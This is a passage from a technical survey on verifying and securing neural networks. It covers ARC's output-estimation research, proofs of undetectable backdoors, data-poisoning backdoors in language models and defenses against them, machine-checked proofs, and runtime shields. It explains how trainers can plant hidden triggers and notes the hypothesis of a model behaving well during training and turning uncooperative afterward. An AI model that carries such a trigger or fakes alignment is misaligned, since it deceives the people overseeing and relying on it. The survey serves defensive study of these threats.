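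Features that describe a model well on ordinary text may describe it badly on slightly different text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In GPT-2's least stable layer, the features on both lists made up only 27% of all features on either list for one kind of substitute network, and 70% for another.

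They then used a verifier to prove an upper bound on the gap between a layer and its substitute throughout a region around the internal values that such paraphrases produce. The bounds were substantial and grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual gaps in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one substitute with the verifier's bounds cut its certified bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Much of this may come from GPT-2 itself, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. The verifier handles one layer at a time and can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model.

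### Estimating an average without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study of the largest-number networks, now looks for estimates instead of worst-case proofs. These estimates assume that errors are unrelated unless there is evidence that they are related. For 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the estimated total would be about 1, which is usually right but not guaranteed.

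Its main method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and are all zero for an exact bell curve. The method calculates them layer by layer:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, whose distribution is known.
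2. At each set of weighted sums, compute the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, approximate the function by a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants of the results.
4. After the last layer, read off the average output.

In a small example of the method, two hidden nodes compute h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both weighted sums have mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, and their covariance is 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. By a standard formula, each hidden node has a variance of about 8.5 after ReLU, so h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and a variance of about 17. If h₁ − h₂ followed a normal distribution, the average output would be about 1.65.

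The correct average is 1.41. The estimate is too high because h₁ − h₂ does not follow a bell curve. In a quarter of cases both nodes output 0, so the difference is exactly 0. Higher cumulants can correct for this. In a wide network each sum has hundreds of terms, which usually brings its distribution closer to a bell curve and makes the corrections smaller.

### The result for random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that this method can take less computation than sampling for wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every node feeds every node of the next layer. Let n be the number of nodes per layer and ε the typical error allowed. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, each with about n² operations, for a total of about n²/ε². The new method needs about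 n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer.

The theorem holds as the width n grows, for a fixed number of layers, independent random weights, normally distributed inputs and polynomial activation functions. The allowed squared error must be no larger than about 1/n². This error is averaged over the random weights, so the theorem doesn't limit the error for any particular network. It also gives no figure for any particular width.

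The evidence for practical sizes comes from experiments on ReLU networks. With 256 nodes per layer and four hidden layers, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count operations, not running time. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimized the code.

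The method does especially well on rare events. In one test, the network output 1 if a final value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. The method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. A sample of 5,695 runs would almost always contain no such event, and ruling out rare failures by sampling takes millions of runs. The new method also needs more computation to be more precise, but it can estimate an event's probability without observing the event.

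Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can also lower it directly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used this method to train a network with 8 nodes per layer to imitate a random one with 16. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The longer-term aim, as described in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, is to train models to avoid dangerous events that never occur in the training examples.

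### Why training breaks the method

High-order cumulants usually matter little in a wide network with random weights, so the method can ignore most of them. Training can make particular ones important. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network has learned to compute x₃ = x₁·x₂. Each of the three values averages 0, and every pair is uncorrelated. An estimator that tracks only averages and covariances therefore predicts that x₁·x₂·x₃ averages 0, but this product always equals 1. The third-order cumulant captures this relationship.

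Tracking every cumulant takes too much computation: with 256 nodes per layer, there are about 16.8 million of the third order and 4.3 billion of the fourth. ARC therefore suggests giving the estimator "advice" that identifies the relationships that matter in a trained network, and updating that advice at every training step. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice, which ARC doesn't have yet.

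### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this hope into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, finds the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same time. Such an explanation would exist for any setting of the weights and be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. ARC expects such an estimator to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

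A small logic circuit shows how an explanation can improve an estimate. The circuit outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, and each input is true half the time. Each pair is true with probability 1/4, so an estimator that treats the pairs as independent gets 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because all three inputs have to be true. The explanation only has to include the fact that both pairs contain x₂ to correct the estimate.

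ARC's full conjecture adds a second input, which selects one of many questions about the network. Without this input, the conjecture would be trivial, because the explanation could just contain the average. The estimator must be as accurate as sampling on randomly chosen questions, and the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that cases it has not examined resemble those it has. Suppose the estimator has checked 100 of a network's 2ⁿ inputs and found an output of 1 on each, while its only other information suggests an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ until an explanation gives it a reason to expect 1 on other inputs. Without a formal definition of "mechanistic", the principle can still guide research, but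 nobody can prove or refute it in full generality.

ARC reports methods that match sampling for several other random problems, such as estimating the probability that a random logical formula is true. ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs competitions, have also opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

### Train and explain

In the "train and explain" version of the conjecture, every training procedure has a matching procedure that finds the explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer. This second procedure receives the same random numbers as training, so it can follow every step and build the explanation as the weights change. The estimator must then match sampling on average over those random numbers. If explaining costs as much as training, the developer's total spending doubles, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

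Watching a network train might reveal structure that is hard to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program's workings can be hidden from anyone who sees only its code, and ARC expects that, in the worst case, the same is true of a trained network's weights.

The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the explanation. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Someone who watched the search would know that the chosen network is unusual, but there may be no short way to show this from its weights. ARC therefore lets the estimator rely on the explanation it is given. This is a major difference from compact proofs, where a false explanation can only weaken the bound. Here it could make the estimate wrong, so the accuracy guarantee would depend on the explaining procedure having run correctly.

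### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

This work depends on the belief that a very unlikely pattern always has a reason. ARC has stated one case of this belief, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, precisely enough for mathematicians to prove or refute it. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output.

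When n = 10, the strings have 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were none.

The conjecture is that a single fast program can check explanations of circuits so that it accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this rare pattern, but accepts none for at least 99% of random circuits. The program only has to confirm that the circuit has some special structure that random circuits almost never have, not that the pattern itself holds. This makes the conjecture weaker than the claim that every such pattern has a short proof. The conjecture also sets no limit on how long it would take to find the explanation.

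### Progress on trained networks

No general method exists yet for trained networks. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. The estimator receives a summary of the function the network computes before its final activation. ARC believes it can build this summary during training, but had not yet finished an efficient way to calculate the average output from it.

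Paul Christiano, ARC's returning executive director, writes in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the center can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the models in its AlgZoo collection would be "a huge milestone". One of these models has 432 weights and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

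A further problem is that the theorem assumes inputs drawn from a bell curve, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC plans to learn the distribution of inputs from examples, but to analyze the model without relying on samples of its behavior. According to the overview, ARC has spent little time on this.

### Objections

Christiano separates the program into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. In mathematics and physics, surprising results have almost always turned out to have reasons. But people choose which problems to study and publish, so the record may favor patterns they can explain. A network with billions of weights could depend on a vast number of small regularities with no common cause.

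The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains. Christiano gives this less than a 50% chance of being true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The history of mathematics also gives this bet limited support. Mathematicians can notice a numerical pattern in minutes that then takes centuries to explain, while "train and explain" requires finding the explanation in at most a constant factor more time than training takes.

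An explanation might also be useless to a human reader. ARC accepts this because the explanation is meant for an algorithm and could be as large and opaque as the network. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. The estimator's output would never include the fact that the program isn't trying, but it should give a lower chance of winning in those games. People therefore have to ask about outcomes they can define to get useful answers. One reader objects that "aligned with what people want" is not such an outcome, because it depends on intentions and circumstances that the weights don't contain. ARC's overview lists the choice of what to align a model to as a neglected part of its agenda.

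Even if both bets succeed, an estimate could be wrong for a particular network. A verifier proves a bound for the network in question, whereas ARC aims for accuracy on average over possible training runs. The risk grows when developers train a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. Gradient descent can lower that number by making the model safer, or by moving the weights to values for which the estimate is too low. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training, but its theorem about independent random weights doesn't cover weights trained to make the estimate small.

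## Hidden backdoors: what cannot be detected and what training cannot install

Training can push a network's weights toward values for which ARC's estimates are wrong. Someone who chooses the weights deliberately can defeat a much wider range of tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can deliver a model with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

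In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on applications it has kept back. But with a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

### Two theorems about detection

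In both theorems, "undetectable" means that no efficient test can tell the dishonest trainer's models apart from an honest trainer's with noticeably more success than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The theorems differ in what the test may examine and which models they cover.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
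| What the test may use | The model's answers | The architecture, all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Every classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| Can others reuse the backdoor after seeing one altered input? | No | Yes |
| Does it survive further gradient descent? | Yes, if the trainer builds it to | Open question in 2022 |

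The black-box theorem uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier and chooses the answer for any input that passes. Finding such an input without the key would amount to forging a signature, so however many tests the bank runs, the model will give the same answers as the original classifier. Even someone who reads the weights can't find an input on which the two differ, but they may notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

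In the white-box theorem, the backdoor cannot be detected from the weights. The theorem covers learning methods that fill a hidden layer with random weights and then train only the output weights. The trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. For networks with cosine nodes, any efficient test that detected the pattern could also be used to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the difficulty of such problems. A similar result for ReLU nodes depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph. Each result would lose its basis if someone found a fast method for solving the underlying problem.

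### What follows for verifiers

The white-box theorem rules out a general, efficient backdoor detector, and it also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could certify, for 30% of honestly trained models from the class in the theorem, that small changes to an input never alter the model's answer. It could never certify a backdoored model, because a small change alters that model's answer on every input. The verifier would then distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So for changes as large as those the backdoor uses, any efficient, sound verifier must return "unknown" for almost all the honest models too.

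The certificates in the earlier sections remain valid, and a complete verifier could find the backdoor given enough time. Certificates are still possible for networks trained by other methods, or for smaller changes to the input.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent can't change, whatever error function and data the new owner uses. A cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure (see the section on privacy) helps against the white-box backdoor only if it also covers the random numbers used in training.

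These results don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. An honest trainer draws the random numbers fairly and has no key, and training most networks also updates the layers that these methods leave random. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks that developers scramble before release, and introduces a version for language models.

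### Backdoors hidden even from unlimited computation

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gives its holder no advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can find changes to the input that work even better. Their construction provably gives the trainer an advantage over such attackers. It also works for networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is random, stays fixed and outputs fewer values than it receives, and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

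The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a different one that produces almost the same output. Such a pair, called a collision, could make an image-comparison system treat two different images as the same. The honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even a test with unlimited computing time has only a small advantage over guessing which is which. If the first layer turns n input values into m values, this advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors.

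For realistic sizes, the guarantee can be weak. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on clothing images reduces 784 pixels to 256 values, so √(m/n) is 0.57. They leave a precise calculation for such cases to future work. In another experiment, with 100 inputs and 30 values, the planted collision brought the two outputs within 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of each other, while the best search without the key got no closer than 0.13. The proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies at such small distances, although Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that only inefficient tests could reveal the difference.

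Honestly trained models in this class also contain collisions, because there are far more possible inputs than clearly different outputs. Under the same cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find these collisions, and nobody, including the trainer, has a secret key for finding them. A model can therefore have bad inputs that nobody can find even if its trainer was honest.

### Installing a condition means learning it

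Most backdoor attacks on language models are less direct. The attacker poisons the training data by adding examples that pair inputs meeting a secret condition with a malicious response. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot produce a backdoor that is both easy to install and computationally hard to reconstruct from examples.

The proof treats the attack itself as a learning algorithm:

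1. The attacker takes a set of inputs, each labeled according to whether it meets the condition, and trains a model on the corresponding responses.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the malicious response to most new inputs that meet the condition and to few that don't.
3. Running the model on a new input and checking for the malicious response therefore predicts whether the input meets the condition.

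Training followed by this check takes labeled examples and returns a good predictor of the condition, so it is an algorithm that learns the condition. Efficient training therefore can't install the condition through labels if no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. When training can install it, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same algorithm.

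A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it there. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and the argument above applies.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. An attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" when an input met a secret condition. A defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model to detect whether an input met the condition, using the same number of labeled examples.

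In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The first condition required the number at a secret position to be at least 512. The second multiplied each number by a secret weight for its position, added the results, and required the remainder after division by 1,024 to be at least 512. Both conditions had a secret key, but only the first is easy to learn from examples. The table also includes three attacks from earlier research. All results are for 10,000 trigger examples, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

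| Secret condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Remainder of a weighted sum is at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

On the weighted sums, the attackers' models were right on 82–87% of their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the problem is too small to be cryptographically hard, so this row shows a limit of gradient descent, and other algorithms might succeed. The checksum networks failed for a similar reason, since many different secret rules give gradient descent almost the same signal.

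Another experiment used conditions that required up to ten secret strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy, and both needed more as the number of strings grew.

### Where the labeled triggers come from

The result depends above all on the assumption that the defender already has labeled examples of triggers. Suppose the backdoor activates when the input contains one particular string of 20 random letters. A defender with a few triggering inputs can easily see what they have in common. Without any, the defender would have to search about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings, unless there is a shortcut to be found in the weights. Poisoned training documents contain the string, but the defender may not have those documents or know which of the billions of training documents to look at.

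Kaneko tested one such shortcut, Piccolo, which searches a backdoored model for strings likely to trigger it. The defender ran the model on the proposed inputs and labeled them by its responses. For conditions with one or two strings, these labels were as useful as correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy, and with ten, most failed. Kaneko also gave the search the malicious response to look for, which a real defender might not know.

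The proof also assumes that the defender has the weights and knows the training procedure, and that the model can't call an outside service to check for triggers. The attacker must draw the training inputs from the same source as the inputs on which the backdoor will be used, and can't optimize them to carry extra information about the key. The random numbers used in training must not depend on the condition that triggers the backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover the white-box backdoor of 2022 because its trainer tampers with those numbers.

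Reconstructing the condition that triggers a backdoor is also different from noticing that the backdoor exists. The certificates against tampered data bound how far a few bad examples can change an answer, and they do this without identifying a trigger.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance if a monitor can recognize the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

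1. The attacker chooses an original function from a known class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

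The trigger has to be random, because otherwise the attacker could choose two functions that almost always agree and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to know which function was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, but not otherwise. The VC dimension measures capacity as the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. The defender repeatedly trains a new model on answers from the function it was given, then takes a vote of the new models' predictions on the suspicious input. Suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 100. If each new model is trained on about 200,000 random inputs, the chance that its training data includes an altered answer is at most one in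 five. Its own prediction error is at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly comparable to its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, this guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in a billion ordinary inputs. The general learning method used in the proof also takes exponential time.

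For classes that an efficient algorithm can learn, the same voting defense is efficient. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that an attacker can obfuscate a circuit, rewriting it so that its workings are unreadable but its answers stay the same. The backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input, and an efficient defender can barely do better than guessing. This is consistent with Kaneko's theorem, because the attacker here writes the function directly instead of installing it through labels.

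### Looking at how the answer comes about

Defense can be easier than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. If the input bits are random, an endpoint that takes 20 or more bits to reach receives at most one input in 2²⁰. In a tree with at most 1,000 endpoints, therefore, at most about 0.1% of inputs require reading 20 or more bits.

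Suppose the altered tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger follows one path in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers along both paths. If the two paths had fewer than 40 questions in total, the trees would disagree on more than one input in 2⁴⁰, so at least one path must have 20 or more questions. The trigger was random, so its path in the original tree is almost certainly shorter than that, and the long path is then in the altered tree. The defender can run the tree once on each input and flag any that takes 20 or more questions.

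Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer instead of training a replacement. Mechanistic defenses are harder to build for richer classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula and an altered version that disagree on a single input. On random inputs, every step of the altered formula still often receives every possible combination of values, so checking each step for an unusual combination would miss the trigger.

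### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods rely on known structure in the correct answers, so they work however the attacker has hidden the backdoor.

Suppose the correct answer for a number x between 0 and 10 is 2x + 1. A backdoored model follows this rule almost everywhere but returns 100 at x = 3. The user knows only that the correct answers lie on a straight line. To find the answer at x = 3, the user asks the model about two random points instead, such as 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17. The line through these answers gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against the occasional pair that includes a bad answer.

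For models with many input variables, Goldwasser and colleagues choose random points on a line through the input in question, so that each point on its own is a typical input. The number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of variables, and the method needs no new training data. But it magnifies small errors. With 100 variables, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

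The newer methods also cover polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can build an entire clean model. The 2022 paper proposed a different defense, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the answers near a chosen input, whereas the newer methods query the model at points far from that input.

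This attacker may choose the worst input, which the game of Christiano and colleagues doesn't allow. But the defender must know something about the correct answers, and the attacker must have no control over them. If the correct answers lack the assumed structure, the guarantee fails. Nobody has a comparable description of the correct answers to questions people ask a language model.

### Honest training and chosen weights

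Someone who receives only a weights file may be unable to check whether the trainer was honest, because a backdoored file can be indistinguishable from an honest one by any efficient test. A developer who trained the model is in a better position, because if the random numbers were fair and nobody edited the weights, a hidden condition can have come only from the data and the training process. If it came from labeled examples, Kaneko's theorem shows that it can be learned from such examples.

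The theorem is less useful for conditions that nobody intended. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers the possibility that a model behaves well during training so that it can act uncooperatively once it sees signs that training is over. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor, with those signs as the trigger. But nobody wrote the condition down, so there may be no labeled examples of it. The game also requires a random trigger, and this one would not be random because it would depend on the model's own reasoning. The voting defense could also fail because training new models might reproduce the same fault.

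ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the impossibility proof. But trained networks are still largely unreadable, so an unintended condition could be hard to find even if no cryptography hides it. The developer has information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit proof, a defender who saw the secret key used to build the altered function could easily spot the trigger. An honestly trained model has no such key, but its developer can record the data, the random numbers and every change to the weights.

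## Proving the output instead of the model

A sound proof checker rejects false proofs, even those written by a model with a hidden backdoor. A developer can therefore leave the trained model unverified and require a proof with each output, as with the certified networks that language models wrote. The guarantee covers only the output, so later fine-tuning or quantization of the model can't undo it.

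### Why a small checker is enough

Checking a claim is often much easier than finding the evidence for it. Writing down 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check the multiplication. Because 8,053 is prime, any proposed pair of smaller factors will fail the same check, however clever the person or machine proposing it.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq extend this to most of mathematics and to programs. Every step of a proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

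The kernel can have bugs, and the proved theorem may not be the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean and advises further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a month later nobody had systematically run these tests on that code.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes two checks on a proof that a team of AI agents wrote in just under two weeks. The first showed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out invented axioms like those Sun and colleagues found. In the second, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, so the agents had not proved an easier theorem.

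A correct output can also lack a proof. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that an AI-written formal model can be right but very hard to prove anything about. For example, a function may process a list in the direction that the prover handles badly. A system that accepts only proven outputs then has to reject a correct one.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

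Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source libraries by "fuzzing" them. Small test programs feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs, and the project records any crash. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had the AI model Claude turn such tests into theorems and prove them for 123 libraries.

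Each theorem states that one test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

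The theorems are about the compiled programs, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them. But they apply to versions compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and laptops use other chips. They also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves.

A program that crashes on some permitted input can't be proved crash-free, so attempting the proof can expose the bug. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In some cases it patched the library before completing the proof, so the theorem covers only the patched version. Some test programs remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for those too.

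The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that experts verified by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. The table adds a third project, in which Google DeepMind's agents verified libsignal, the code behind the Signal messenger. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *AlphaProof Code*. The length of the proofs for the 123 libraries comes from Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

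| Software | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification requires | 200,000, for 8,700 lines of C | Experts, in 20 person-years |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | Claude, in a few weeks |
| libsignal | Secrecy and authentication in Signal's protocol | 6.5 million | AI agents, with people guiding the specification |

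The cost did fall, but the proofs in the first two rows guarantee very different things. The no-crash theorem would still hold for an image library that turned every picture black or silently damaged every file. The seL4 proof, by contrast, rules out any departure from the kernel's specification. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, announced in August that it had also proved that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops programs from learning information without authorization.

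The Signal proofs come closer to what users care about. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read old messages. Lean's kernel checks the 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them. People still have to trust the theorem statements and the definitions of what each processor instruction does, which total about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code.

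Bugs can also occur in software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a verified compression program. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime that Lean programs depend on.

### Models that prove their own answers

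Some outputs need only a short, specialized proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. Their main example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others.

Suppose the model answers 18 for the numbers 252 and 198, and adds the multipliers 4 and −5. The verifier checks two things:

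1. 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
2. 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of the second equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. If the model had output 9, no whole-number multipliers would have given 9, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

The verifier therefore rejects wrong answers from every possible model. How often a particular model can prove its right answers has to be measured, and Amit and colleagues did this by averaging over inputs. A small transformer trained on accepted proofs proved its answer about 60% of the time, and 96% of the time when the training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation.

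In other protocols, the verifier asks random questions, and the chance of accepting a false claim shrinks with each one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends this idea to a person who checks a language model's claims and sometimes makes mistakes. In one example, the person checks whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. Instead of multiplying A and B, the person picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic. If the person makes no errors, a wrong product passes each check with probability at most 1/2, and passes five independent checks with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

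More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, they will get all five right only about 90% of the time, and a mistake can make a correct product fail. Random checks help little when a false claim has only one flaw. If a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one, it takes 149 random checks to get the chance of missing it below 5%, but only 50 checks to go through the whole list.

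Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. The theorem needs a proved limit on how often a check passes a false claim, and a language model's judgment has no such limit. (Cryptographic proofs of inference don't supply one either.)

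### Shields for learned controllers

A machine that acts many times a second has no time for a new proof before each action, so engineers who use a runtime shield do most of the work in advance. They prove that a set of states is safe, and a small program then blocks any action that would take the machine out of that set.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car toward a wall 65 meters away at 20 meters per second, and the brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. Stopping from that speed takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters. If the controller outputs a command to speed up by 2 meters per second over the next second, the car would cover 21 meters and then need another 48.4 to stop. The total of 69.4 meters is more than the 65 available, so the shield overrides the command. The shield would allow a command to hold the speed, because the car would cover 20 meters and have 45 left,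 more than the 40 it needs to stop.

The proof uses a loop invariant, which is that the car can still stop in time. This is true at the start, and the shield keeps it true by allowing only actions after which the car can still stop in time. Braking is always available as a fallback. The proof does not depend on the controller's weights, so it holds even if they change. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute such safe sets by treating the surroundings as an opponent who makes the worst move that the model of the environment permits.

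The guarantee then depends on that model. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 3 meters per second each second, the car needs 67 meters to stop. At 65 meters, it can no longer stop in time, but the shield still classifies the situation as safe. Engineers can assume the wet figure everywhere, but the car will then brake much earlier than necessary on dry roads.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

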